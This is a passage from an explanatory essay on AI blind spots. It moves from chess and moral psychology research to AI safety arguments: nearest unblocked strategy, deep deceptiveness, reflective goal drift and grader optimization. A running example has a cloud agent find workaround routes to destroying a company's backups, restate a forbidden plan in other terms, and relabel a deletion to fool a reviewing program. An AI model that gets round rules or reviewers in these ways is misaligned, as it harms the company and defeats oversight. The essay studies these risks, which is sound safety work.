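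In a third experiment, five grandmasters and seven weaker players, all specialists in the same line of play, correctly rejected its standard plan because of where one bishop stood. In the next position the bishop stood on the same square, but other changes made the plan work again. One grandmaster and all seven weaker players misjudged this position. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it, so their mistake was about an option that they had thought of.

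This is the most direct evidence that skill closes such gaps in people, although it compares players of different strength rather than following the same players as they improve. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this to knowledge, as stronger players have seen the rarer patterns more often and recall them more easily.

They rule out patience as the explanation because the players who failed had searched about as long as those who succeeded. But more patience might still have helped. Candidate Masters gave up on the original position after a median of eight seconds, yet they needed two minutes on average to find the shorter mate when the familiar one was removed. Some of that extra time would probably have been wasted. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports from eye-tracking that a player's first idea keeps steering attention toward whatever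 fits it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives.

Players drop a familiar idea more easily when they see it fail. In another eye-tracking study, *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, all the experts avoided a familiar move that was a blunder, and they gradually looked away from it. But the failure has to be visible. In one of the 2008 positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and a quarter of the grandmasters and International Masters still missed the best move. A cloud agent that has already met its savings target is like a player who has found the smothered mate.

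### Immoral acts under time pressure

The missed options in these games would not have harmed anyone. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, studied options that would. Participants read about people with a problem, such as a driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various solutions were possible. The driver's options included an ordinary one (taking a taxi), a physically impossible one (levitating), an irrational one (selling the car in exchange for a ride) and an immoral one (hijacking a passing car).

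In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), half the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge whether acts were possible, and the rest had as long as they liked. The hurried group called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with time to reflect rarely did.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the finding in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study's plan before they collected the data. The effect varied with how immoral the act was, but a wartime setting, where people accept the killing of enemy soldiers, didn't change it as the researchers had expected.

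*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* found the same pattern with 192 people and 240 acts. In one story, a mother about to serve a cake to a class that includes a child with a nut allergy realizes that the cake contains nuts. One of her immoral options is to lie about the ingredients. Hurry made people more willing to call physically impossible acts possible, so a habit of saying no can't explain the pattern. Random answering doesn't explain it either, because hurry made answers to different questions agree more closely, and random answers would have agreed less.

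These experiments don't show that the immoral options would never have occurred to the participants, who had just read about them. The questions were also about what somebody else could do. "Impossible" may be a quick way of saying that nobody would do such a thing. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* raises a similar doubt about young children, who often say that improbable or immoral events can't happen. Children aged six to eight seem to know that improbable events differ from impossible ones, because they report trouble picturing only the impossible ones.

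### Which options come to mind

Other researchers ask people to produce options themselves. *What Comes to Mind?* asked people for the first quantities they thought of, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. The answers reflected a mix of what people considered likely and what they considered good. In nine experiments with 3,972 Americans, *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* found that stored estimates of an action's value determine which few candidates come to mind. People then work out the likely results of those candidates.

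*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed such research and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. On this account, people don't think of immoral acts largely because those acts are seldom useful. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people want to be practical, so they set immoral and irrational acts aside and focus on options worth their time.

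If so, the filter protects other people only while harmful acts usually turn out badly for the person who does them. A person who has often gained from cheating would have a stored estimate that favors cheating. People's filters differ. *Risk preferences in option generation* found that people more inclined to take risks also think of more risky options.

People also need to think about harmful acts to protect themselves. In *The impossibility of immorality* (Medical Xpress, 2017), Phillips suggests that people use one system to govern their own actions and another to anticipate wrongdoing by others. A homeowner who has worked out how a burglar would get in also knows how to break into the house next door. Likewise, an agent that guards a company's backups has to consider how an attacker might delete them.

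### Thinking of an act and choosing it

People given time to reflect are more likely to see immoral acts as possible, but not reliably more likely to approve of them. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, people with more time were more likely to call immoral acts possible and about equally likely to call them permissible. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* used dilemmas in which a person can accept harm to someone for a greater overall benefit. Participants favored the greater benefit in 48.6% of cases under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay, but the difference was not significant. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* also found no significant effect of time pressure on moral judgments.

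Replications have not supported some earlier studies that suggested thinking time changes moral choices. One experiment with 72 people found that time pressure increased cheating, but *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated it with 428 people and found no such effect. Another study reported that prompting people to reflect made them more willing to accept harm for a greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce that result.

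Thinking about a temptation in advance may even help people resist it. Scientific American's *Why Honest People Do Dishonest Things* describes research in which a writing exercise led people to anticipate temptation and affected how ethically they then behaved. Much human restraint probably comes from thinking of harmful options and rejecting them. People's good behavior is therefore weak evidence against the claim that reflection removes blind spots, because they can behave well after a blind spot has gone.

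Strong incentives probably matter more over a long period than in a rushed moment. Players in the planning game kept stopping at large losses even when it cost them money, but they had to plan many short sequences in one session. Someone deep in debt can spend months thinking about fraud, so a quick judgment that fraud is impossible is unlikely to keep them from it for long.

### One person's discovery

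An option that most players overlook can seem obvious once somebody points it out. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other chess experts both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked how many players would find the shorter one. One of the 12 said that no Master would miss it. The experts guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but the true figures were 18% and 0%.

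Blind spots are therefore less likely to last in a group. If each Master has an 18% chance of finding the shorter mate, the chance that at least one of ten will find it is about 86%, assuming they work independently. That player can show the others in seconds. A group is also more likely to find and share harmful options, and the first person to think of one may be its least cautious member. But the discovery can reach people who want to prevent the harm. A bank that learns about a new kind of fraud can start checking for it.

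Copies of an AI model have the same training, so their blind spots probably overlap more than those of ten chess players. However, a developer can pass one copy's discovery on to all the others.

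## How a general problem solver can get round a block on one kind of thought

Most of the blind spots described so far arose by accident. A developer could also try to create one, for example by training the cloud agent to drop any thought of deleting the backups. AI safety researchers have given three arguments that such a block will fail if the agent is a good enough general problem solver. All three start from the fact that the block changes only how the agent thinks. Deleting the backups would still save $3,000 a month, and an agent looking for savings has many ways to find that one.

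### The nearest plan that nobody has forbidden

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the first argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an agent's best plan is X, and its programmers attach a penalty to X. The agent's next choice is likely to be a plan that closely resembles X but avoids the penalty, because whatever made X attractive also makes similar plans attractive.

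Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. As it learns more about the world, it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing an unlisted drug. When they penalize drugging people by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After a patch, the AI may go back to harmless work, such as helping people take out the garbage, so the patch seems to have worked until the AI can think of more options.

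For the cloud agent, the sequence might go like this.

| Rules in force | Best remaining plan | Saving per month | Effect on the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delete the backups | $3,000 | Gone at once |
| No deleting backups | Set the retention period to zero days | $3,000 | Gone overnight |
| Also no changes to retention | Let the storage contract lapse | $3,000 | Gone when the contract ends |
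| Also no lapsed contracts | Stop making backups and let the old ones expire | $2,900 | Gone within weeks |
| Also no pauses in backups | Leave the large databases out of the backups | $2,700 | Still there, but nearly useless |

Four rules have cost the agent a tenth of the saving and left the company hardly any safer.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern.

1. The agent chooses plans by their consequences, or searches in some other way that would favor a forbidden plan's neighbors for the same reasons.
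2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbors. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If a program dislikes playing in the center, its programmers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them does the same job.
3. Nobody has given the agent a complete definition of what is good or bad. Chess fails this one. It is a rich game, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers never have to patch a chess program's idea of winning.

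The cloud agent meets all three. It compares plans by their effect on the bill, a cloud account has many settings that affect each other, and "keep our data recoverable" is harder to define than it sounds. For example, it is unclear whether a backup that takes three weeks to restore would count. Yudkowsky makes the same point about "poisonous". The word covers an extremely complicated set of molecules, so "anything that isn't poisonous" only seems like a simple instruction.

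Businesses provide some evidence for the pattern. When a government bans a profitable scheme, they very often switch to a similar one that keeps to the letter of the law, although Yudkowsky grants that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early software example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the game's rules acted as patches, and several times Eurisko found a strategy close to the one a change had ruled out.

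In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, a reader named Paul objected that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximize one thing minus a makeshift penalty, since that looks doomed. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options, which he expected them to do. A language-model agent has no written formula to add a penalty to, but the first precondition can still hold if training rewarded the agent for finding savings by any available means.

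### Learning the rule behind the examples

A list of bans fails partly because each ban covers so little. Stuart Armstrong considered a remedy in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds two more bans. The robot could learn what the bans have in common and leave all vases alone, instead of following each ban literally. Even the first ban takes some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize white vases in every room and light.

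Armstrong hoped this could go much further. A robot given the rules "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey people who are drunk" might infer one that nobody had mentioned, such as "don't imprison small children". He left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough, and whether the robot would learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that this helps only if the simplest rule is the one the programmers meant. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a simpler rule than "do what these people want" and may fit the data just as well.

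Both kinds of rule are consistent with the bans in the table. The cloud agent could learn "make sure the company can restore its data", which would protect the backups even against plans nobody has thought of. It could also learn "leave alone anything labeled backup", which would not protect a copy of the database stored under another name. The Go defenses are a reason for caution, since training against some rings of stones carried over poorly to others.

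### How many routes, and how strong an aversion

In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy seriously but argues that how serious it is depends on how many routes to takeover are open. If an AI could take over the world in a huge number of ways, an aversion to lying would still leave it many honest ones, and even an AI with excellent principles would look for a principled way to take over. If its developers have closed most of the routes by other means, such as limiting what it can access, its aversions have far fewer left to block.

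Suppose the cloud agent recognizes any given harmful route as harmful 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of recognizing every harmful route is 97% if three are open, 37% if a hundred are, and practically zero if a thousand are. Assuming independence is pessimistic for an agent that has learned a general rule, because one rule covers many routes, though a gap in the rule can also cause the agent to miss many of them.

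The aversion also needs enough weight that the agent won't set it aside when the gain is large. Carlsmith advises against making it absolute, because an agent that gave infinite weight to never lying could become obsessed with reducing the tiniest chance that something it said counted as a lie. A cloud agent with an absolute rule about backups might refuse to touch the account at all. He therefore expects any such aversion to have a finite weight, which developers would have to balance against the agent's usefulness.

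A simple model shows how weight can make up for an imperfect idea of what is forbidden. Suppose the agent's aversion to destroying backups is worth $10,000 a month to it, and it applies that aversion to each plan in proportion to how well the plan fits its idea of destroying backups. It goes ahead only if

saving > fit × $10,000

Setting the retention period to zero days might have a fit of 0.6. The aversion would then be worth $6,000, more than the $3,000 saving, so the agent would reject the plan despite only partly recognizing it. Leaving out the large databases might have a fit of 0.2, and the agent would go ahead. At a company whose backups cost $8,000 a month, the agent would also set the retention period to zero.

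Carlsmith makes a similar point with two imaginary AIs. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior in training. The second AI may still behave honestly in the cases that matter, just as two people whose ideas of honesty differ in odd cases usually agree in everyday ones. He adds that recognizing a cat in an unusual photo takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible, because producing the image exaggerates every error in the concept. He thinks an aversion that filters out forbidden plans is more like recognizing the cat.

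That comparison works best for an agent that meets only a few harmful plans. An agent that compares thousands of plans and keeps the most profitable one that passes the filter is in effect searching for the filter's errors. KataGo judged almost all ordinary positions well, but an opponent rewarded for beating it found the rings that it misjudged. Carlsmith expects similar pressure on the boundaries of a forbidden category. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability with few dangerous options, and he calls relying on strange motives in smarter-than-human AIs extremely dangerous.

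If his hope comes true, the agent will understand the harmful plan and reject the deletion. The company's safety would then no longer depend on a blind spot.

### The same plan in other terms

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, made the second argument in 2023, when he wrote about what he called deep deceptiveness. The argument concerns an AI trained not to have deceptive thoughts, and it can be put in four steps.

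1. The AI learns to drop any thought that it recognizes as deceptive or as leading toward deception.
2. It also learns general skills, such as noticing that a line of thought has stalled, simplifying a problem, restating it in other terms, solving it there and carrying the answer back. Training rewards these skills on many harmless tasks.
3. The block works on thoughts in the terms in which the AI learned it. It may not recognize the same idea in a restated problem.
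4. The general skills can therefore lead the AI to a plan that deceives people, although no single step looks deceptive.

Soares attributes the problem to the world as much as to the AI. If deceiving people would serve the AI's goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts can reach it in many ways. The AI seldom needs openly deceptive thoughts for its work, so blocking them does little harm, but it would be crippled if it could not look at a problem from another angle. Blocking every abstract restatement of deceptive thoughts could also damage harmless skills, such as playing strategy games.

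The same thing could happen with the backups. The company asks the agent to save $9,000 a month, and the agent gets stuck at $6,000 because it discards every thought about deleting backups. It then restates the bill as a list of numbered items, each with its cost and the number of running programs that use it, and looks for the most expensive items that nothing uses. Backup storage is now item 27, which costs $3,000 and isn't used by any running program, so the solution is to remove it.

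The company could still stop the deletion, because the agent has to turn "drop item 27" into a command, and a check on commands could catch it. Deception is harder to catch at that stage, since the finished plan may consist entirely of ordinary requests and messages.

Soares adds that the AI may discover the block. If it can complete a line of thought in the restated problem but not in the original, an AI that monitors its own work has a reason to look for the cause. He also warns against relying on good behavior early in training, because an AI may seem honest only because it hasn't yet learned the skills to get round the block. It can build those skills gradually on harmless problems and then apply them to deception for the first time without warning.

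The argument rests on an invented story, not an experiment, and Soares describes the story's details as unlikely. He claims that any set of mental tools powerful enough for hard scientific work can combine in ways its developers didn't foresee. A researcher who read a draft asked why an AI would get round a block in such an elaborate way when a more mundane one might work. Soares thought the question was fair. Developers would probably find mundane routes easier to predict and train against.

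Soares allows two solutions. The first is to build an AI whose goals really aren't better served by deception. However hard it thinks about whether deception would serve them better, the answer will be no. The second is to keep the AI's skills from ever combining in a way that reveals the benefits of deception. This would be a lasting blind spot, and Soares doesn't call it impossible. But he thinks developers would need to understand the AI's thinking very well. They would probably have to control which subjects it thinks about, and have people review every new combination of skills that suddenly made success look much more likely.

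*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* develops the first solution. A model that can work out a deceptive plan in this roundabout way can also understand that the plan will deceive people, but it doesn't think about that. If "do not deceive the human" is one of its own goals, it has a reason to think about it, and success depends on whether it is capable enough to notice and prevent the deception. Greater ability then makes the model safer instead of helping it get round a block.

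### Stepping back from a failing approach

The third argument is about an agent's view of its own goals. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) examines AIs that behave as intended only as long as they don't think hard about their own values. James Lucassen, who first made the argument, calls this unreflective alignment. He considers it the most promising approach available, because values that survive any amount of reflection seem even harder to build. But he sees a threat to it, and his argument for this has four premises.

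1. Long tasks require the ability to step back, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working and returning to a higher goal to choose another.
2. This ability is useful at every level of almost every task, so an AI will learn it in a very general form.
3. An AI that has learned it in a general form will sometimes step back all the way to its values and examine them.
4. If an AI's alignment is unreflective, examining its values will make it misaligned.

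The cloud agent might have a stack of goals, with "do what the company wants" at the top, then "cut the bill", "compress the old logs" and "install this compression tool". If the tool doesn't work, the agent steps back one level and looks for another. If the logs turn out to be small, it steps back two levels and looks for other savings. The worry is that this skill will eventually take it to the top of the stack, where it will ask why it does what the company wants.

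To support the third premise, Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should step back as soon as remaking its plan from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back earlier wastes time on working out the same plan again, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will abandon. When an agent's alignment is unreflective, examining its values would change what it does next, so by this rule it should examine them.

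However, an agent can't know whether reconsidering would change its plan until it has reconsidered. Replanning from every level before every action would be far too slow, so Lucassen and colleagues expect real agents only to approximate the rule. An agent that relies on a quick guess may keep underrating the value of questioning its highest goal, much as a tree search can neglect a good move with a low prior.

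The researchers looked for early signs of this behavior in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, a model had to solve quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers interrupted it at regular intervals and asked whether it should change its approach. A model that follows the rule should start answering yes just before it switches. GPT-4 answered yes more often shortly before the switch, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

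This is weak evidence. Different wordings of the question gave noticeably different answers, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that a model couldn't factor, but both equations in the paper's sample transcripts do factor. For example, 2x² − 32x + 78 equals 2(x − 3)(x − 13). At least some of the changes of approach were therefore unnecessary.

In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. Sometimes they preferred card A to B, B to C, and C to A, forming a cycle. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always removed it, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to give up unstable preferences once they examine them. But correcting inconsistent card choices is very different from changing one's values,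 because Dominion has a clear objective and a cycle is a mistake in pursuing it.

A third experiment used a bandit problem with three options and showed no clear trend among the more capable models. While preparing it, the researchers noticed that a model would often choose the first option every time because its payout seemed high, so they had to add a reminder to try the others. Lucassen and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

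### Why people seldom question their highest goals

Lucassen has published his own doubts about the argument. It works only if all four premises are true, and if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were would be only 41%. He also distrusts predictions that an AI will need some ability because people need it. He had the impression that such predictions usually turn out wrong, although he looked for a concrete example and couldn't find one.

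His third doubt is based on how people behave. They reconsider failing methods all the time, but they can spend years on a career or project without asking whether it still serves any purpose. Human intelligence is enough for scientific research, so an AI could perhaps do research too without examining its highest goals.

Jeremy Gillen answered that people usually step back because something has failed. Most people's life plans are fairly easy to carry out, so they seldom fail badly enough to make people do this. Developers want AIs to do much harder work, in which whole approaches fail again and again, and each failure leads the AI to reconsider goals higher in its stack. Lucassen agreed that this significantly weakened his comparison. He was about to reply that even total failure needn't make anyone reconsider their highest goals, but he remembered that failures in his own alignment research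 had made him question whether to do such research at all.

He still thought developers could control the process by training an AI to recover quickly from recent mistakes but only slowly from older ones, and by restarting it whenever it got stuck. Gillen objected that an AI that can't notice its older mistakes would never become more than moderately good at solving problems. If Gillen is right, this method preserves the blind spot only in AIs that developers don't trust with the hardest tasks.

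Lucassen supports the fourth premise by comparing an AI to people who try to reconcile conflicting moral intuitions and end up with extreme views. Gillen was unconvinced by this too. The premise is true by definition, since unreflective alignment is the kind that reflection would undo. Whether a particular AI has that kind is still an open question. The cloud agent might examine its reluctance to delete the backups, see that without them a disk failure would ruin the company, and become more reluctant.

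*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* applies the same worry to language-model agents. It describes a hypothetical future agent that is very helpful and thinks at length during complex tasks, and suggests that researchers can study some of the resulting questions in current models. Its author finds it obvious that such an agent would reason about its own goals, but reports that expert colleagues found the idea unintuitive in several ways.

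### AIXI and a skewed prior

Lucassen argues more broadly, in passing, that an AI that does original research has to be good at seeing through illusions, and nobody can tell it in advance which ones it will meet. So he thinks developers shouldn't expect it to miss only the illusion that keeps it safe. He compares the extreme case to trying to fool AIXI by skewing its prior, when AIXI always moves toward the correct answer whatever its prior.

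If the task is only to predict a sequence of bits that a program generates, the method behind AIXI makes a limited number of errors, and basing its prior on a different universal computer changes that limit only by a constant. But no such guarantee holds for an agent that chooses actions. The dogmatic prior that Leike and Hutter constructed can keep AIXI following almost any policy that it expects to bring some reward.

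Lucassen's remark is therefore false about AIXI, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee an escape from every block. But the result offers developers little practical help. Lucassen is worried about agents that question their own assumptions, and AIXI has no step for questioning its prior. Researchers also built the dogmatic prior by hand, and nobody knows how to give a trained language model a belief that no evidence can weaken.

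### Whether the agent still wants the result

The three arguments make a strong case against any block that depends on surface features, such as a command, a phrase or a line on a bill. An agent that still wants the result and keeps searching will probably find it under another description. But the arguments depend on the agent still wanting the result, and on its task giving it a reason to search where the result can be found.

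Readers of Soares's argument debated the first assumption. One imagined an AI that judges whole plans and also counts "find something that works like deception but isn't technically deception" as a deceptive plan. Such an AI wouldn't try to get round its own aversion, so it could do so only by chance. Others replied that any thorough search for ways to solve a problem will keep running into deceptive ones, because the AI finds them with the same search it uses to learn biology. Another reply was that an aversion able to keep up with an AI's growing skills would amount to a goal of the AI's own, and that nobody knows how to instill such a goal reliably.

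*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* discusses the second assumption in a dialog based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. It claims that if all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring power and resources in ways that harm people. Human values are complicated, so few of the plans that work will happen to respect them. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the search, and it would affect even a system that only writes plans for others to carry out.

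Richard Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the dialog, replied in the comments that the same reasoning could be applied to beating a chess grandmaster, writing a great poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. He argued that it clearly fails for chess but may well hold for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks.

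Some readers answered that a sufficiently powerful general AI would be dangerous even when playing chess, because it might try to distract or blackmail its opponent. Ngo agreed that such an AI would be dangerous with almost any task, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each task. That AI might be far better at science than at gaining power, and so have little need for harmful plans.

With a target of $5,000 a month, the cloud agent has no reason to look for a way round its block, but with a target of $9,000 it does.

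## Why an agent might keep its own search narrow

In a series of essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a capable agent has its own reasons not to examine every plan. The agent's estimates of how good its plans are will be imperfect, so the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that it has badly misjudged. The arguments in the previous section instead treat a narrow search as a handicap that a capable agent will overcome.

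### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the cloud agent compares ten plans that would each save $1,000 a month. The agent doesn't know this, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $500. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to save about $1,770, because it is the one the agent overestimated most. With a thousand such plans, the top plan will appear to save about $2,620 on average but will still save only $1,000. This is called the optimizer's curse.

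A wider search can still help if some plans really are better than others. Suppose the true savings vary as much as the errors do, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Suppose also that one plan in 100,000 is a trap that looks better than any ordinary plan but would cost $100,000. If the agent draws plans at random and carries out the one that looks best, its average results are as follows.

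| Plans compared | Apparent saving of the best ordinary plan | Its true saving | Chance of picking a trap | Average result, traps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,090 | $1,540 | 0.01% | $1,530 |
| 100 | $2,770 | $1,890 | 0.1% | $1,780 |
| 1,000 | $3,290 | $2,150 | 1% | $1,130 |
| 10,000 | $3,720 | $2,360 | 10% | −$7,380 |

The agent does best when it stops after considering roughly a hundred plans. Ordinary errors only make it too optimistic, but each additional plan raises the chance of a trap. At 10,000 plans, about one search in ten ends in a $100,000 loss.

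Turner and Baker think any evaluator people could write will have such traps once the plans are long and varied enough. For example, an AI might rate plans by predicting how many diamonds a panel of people, after thinking for 5,000 years, would expect each plan to produce. Some long series of commands would impair the panel's thinking and make it report an enormous number. The same problem arises with goals as simple as planting flowers.

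One remedy is to distrust unusually high estimates, but the agent then needs to know how large its errors can be, and a wide search will also find the plans where it is wrong about that. Another researcher told Turner that agents have to live with the curse, since the plan with the best estimate is still the best choice. Turner replied that a small error is very different from a maximal one. Someone choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but that mistake is unlikely to be a disaster.

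The researcher Vivek Hebbar suggested imagining that an agent able to reason about its own thinking evaluates the plan "look at everything and do whatever scores highest". Even a flawed evaluator could predict that this plan would end in a trap and give it a low score. Gwern's rule that an agent should keep planning while the benefits outweigh the downsides still applies, but the downsides now include the risk of picking a trap.

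The optimizer's curse gives an agent a reason to limit its search, but not to keep the same limit as its judgment improves. If better judgment made traps a hundred times rarer in the example, the agent would do best by comparing nearly 10,000 plans.

### The child who wants to work hard and the child who wants good marks for it

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son neglects his schoolwork. In one version, she makes him care about working hard, and in the other, about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work.

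At first the two boys behave alike. Then the second boy gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they bring him near the teacher, so he starts to work a little less and spend more time at the gym. When he becomes far more intelligent than she is, he looks for any argument or string of symbols that would sharply raise her rating, whether or not it involves work. The first boy has no use for such a string, since it wouldn't get work done.

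Turner calls the second boy's motivation grader optimization. A grader optimizer mainly or only wants a high score from some evaluator, which can be imaginary, as when the boy consults a mental model of his mother. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer, because they want the fun rather than the rating. Nor does an agent become a grader optimizer just because developers score it during training, unless it comes to want the scores.

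Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent agent trying to fool it, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that when AI systems help to train or check a main system, the main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it uses the helper's output as its training signal, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output.

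Suppose a second program reviews the cloud agent's proposals. If the agent wants the reviewer's approval, it has a reason to find out whether calling a plan "optimize the storage life cycle" gets a better score than calling it "delete the backups". It has no reason to look for a misleading description if it wants the company to spend less without losing anything the company needs.

### How values steer which plans come up

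Turner claims that the first boy's values act before he thinks of a lazy plan, by influencing what he thinks about next, so he doesn't need a filter to reject such plans afterward.

In Turner's account of the boy's first day back at school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in math class. That conflicts with his wish to work hard, so he thinks about how to get away. He mentions a homework problem and walks off. His thinking never leads him toward deceiving himself about how hard he works, so he has no such plan to reject.

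On this view, a person's values consist of many learned influences, which Turner calls shards, each active only in some situations. Turner sketched a simple planner along these lines. It starts from a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts one that would improve the predicted result, and repeats, without ever comparing all possible plans. Experience also shapes the changes it generates. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman come up with different plans because they have spent years learning different things.

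A commenter used GPT-3 to show how much the search method matters. Asking the model for a 600-token essay praising a company should produce a reasonable one. Searching all texts of that length for the one with the highest score would probably produce something like the word "good" repeated 600 times.

Another commenter argued that the two approaches are closer than they look. Suppose an agent values good results but also pays a cost for departing from its usual distribution of plans. The best policy then gives each plan a probability proportional to

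prior × e^(value of the plan)

For example, suppose a harmless plan saves $2,000 and has almost all of the prior probability, while deleting the backups saves $3,000 and has a prior probability of one in a million. If each $1,000 counts as one unit of value, the extra saving multiplies the odds of deletion by e, or about 2.7, so deletion stays very rare. If each $100 counts as one unit, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the agent deletes the backups 2% of the time. At $50 per unit, the multiplier is about 485 million and the agent almost always deletes them. Learned habits therefore keep a plan rare only while its extra value is small compared with how strongly they disfavor it.

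### Is this still a grader?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, thought Turner was really criticizing simple graders that nobody updates. If a grader compares plans with a billion stored patterns, it can lose a few without much effect, just as the boy can lose a few habits and still value hard work.

Byrnes also argued that giving the AI values of its own only hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds, but its idea of a diamond differs slightly from hers. She would see it searching for cases where the two ideas differ, while the AI would think it had found a brilliant way to make diamonds. After further discussion, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his unclear writing and clarified that a grader optimizer is an agent that mainly seeks the score. This clarification answers the first objection better than the second, because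 an agent with slightly wrong values can still do harm without fooling itself.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner's sketch of a planner looks like an ordinary one, since it proposes changes, scores them and keeps those with better scores. Turner replied that an agent that learned by making diamonds will think of ways to make diamonds, while one that learned by getting high scores will think of ways to influence the scorer. He admitted that he couldn't define the difference satisfactorily. Shah accepted that an agent's history matters but said Turner hadn't explained why the training would produce the right values. Shah was also unsure which kind of agent would do less damage if its training went slightly wrong.

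Another commenter expected a mature agent to turn its values into explicit goals instead of relying on habit. If the hard-working boy moves to a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother and online classes, his old habits no longer fit. But he can notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal, and plan around the new distractions. A superintelligent AI might likewise combine all its values into one explicit goal and search for whatever best achieves it, so its old habits would no longer narrow the search.

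A reply pointed out that people rarely abandon "don't kill" or "be a good friend" when they adopt a broader moral theory, because their existing values make them reluctant to. Making a value explicit can also extend it. In the same discussion, the commenter imagined someone who dislikes spiders and agrees to sleep in a haunted house for a bet. The dislike alone might not prevent this, because the person never thinks of spiders when imagining the night. Someone who knows they dislike spiders can check every plan for them and turn the bet down. If the cloud agent valued the company's data, the same habit of checking could help it recognize that a retention period of zero days threatens the backups.

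Turner also considered the objection that becoming smarter means considering more options, which would bring the curse back. He answered that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smarter" in a way that makes it fool itself. It therefore has to solve a version of the alignment problem for its future self. These are thought experiments and don't measure how often trained agents limit their search for this reason.

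### Whether a trained agent seeks reward

In other work from 2022, Turner questioned whether reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the older view that such agents have an incentive to wirehead, or take a shortcut to the reward sensor. If the older view is right, a capable agent will eventually look for every action that could raise its reward.

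Turner argued that a trained agent isn't, in general, a reward seeker, by which he meant an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as "that's trash, so pick it up". If the robot never reached the button early in training, no press has strengthened the thought "get to the button". By the time the robot understands what the button does, it cares about trash and has no reason to press the button.

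Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't show that they will aim for reward, because it also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their overriding aim.

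Critics replied that this describes model-free learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions but doesn't predict their results. An agent that plans could work out that the button brings reward before pressing it. Whether it would press the button still depends on its goals, but it doesn't have to discover the option by accident.

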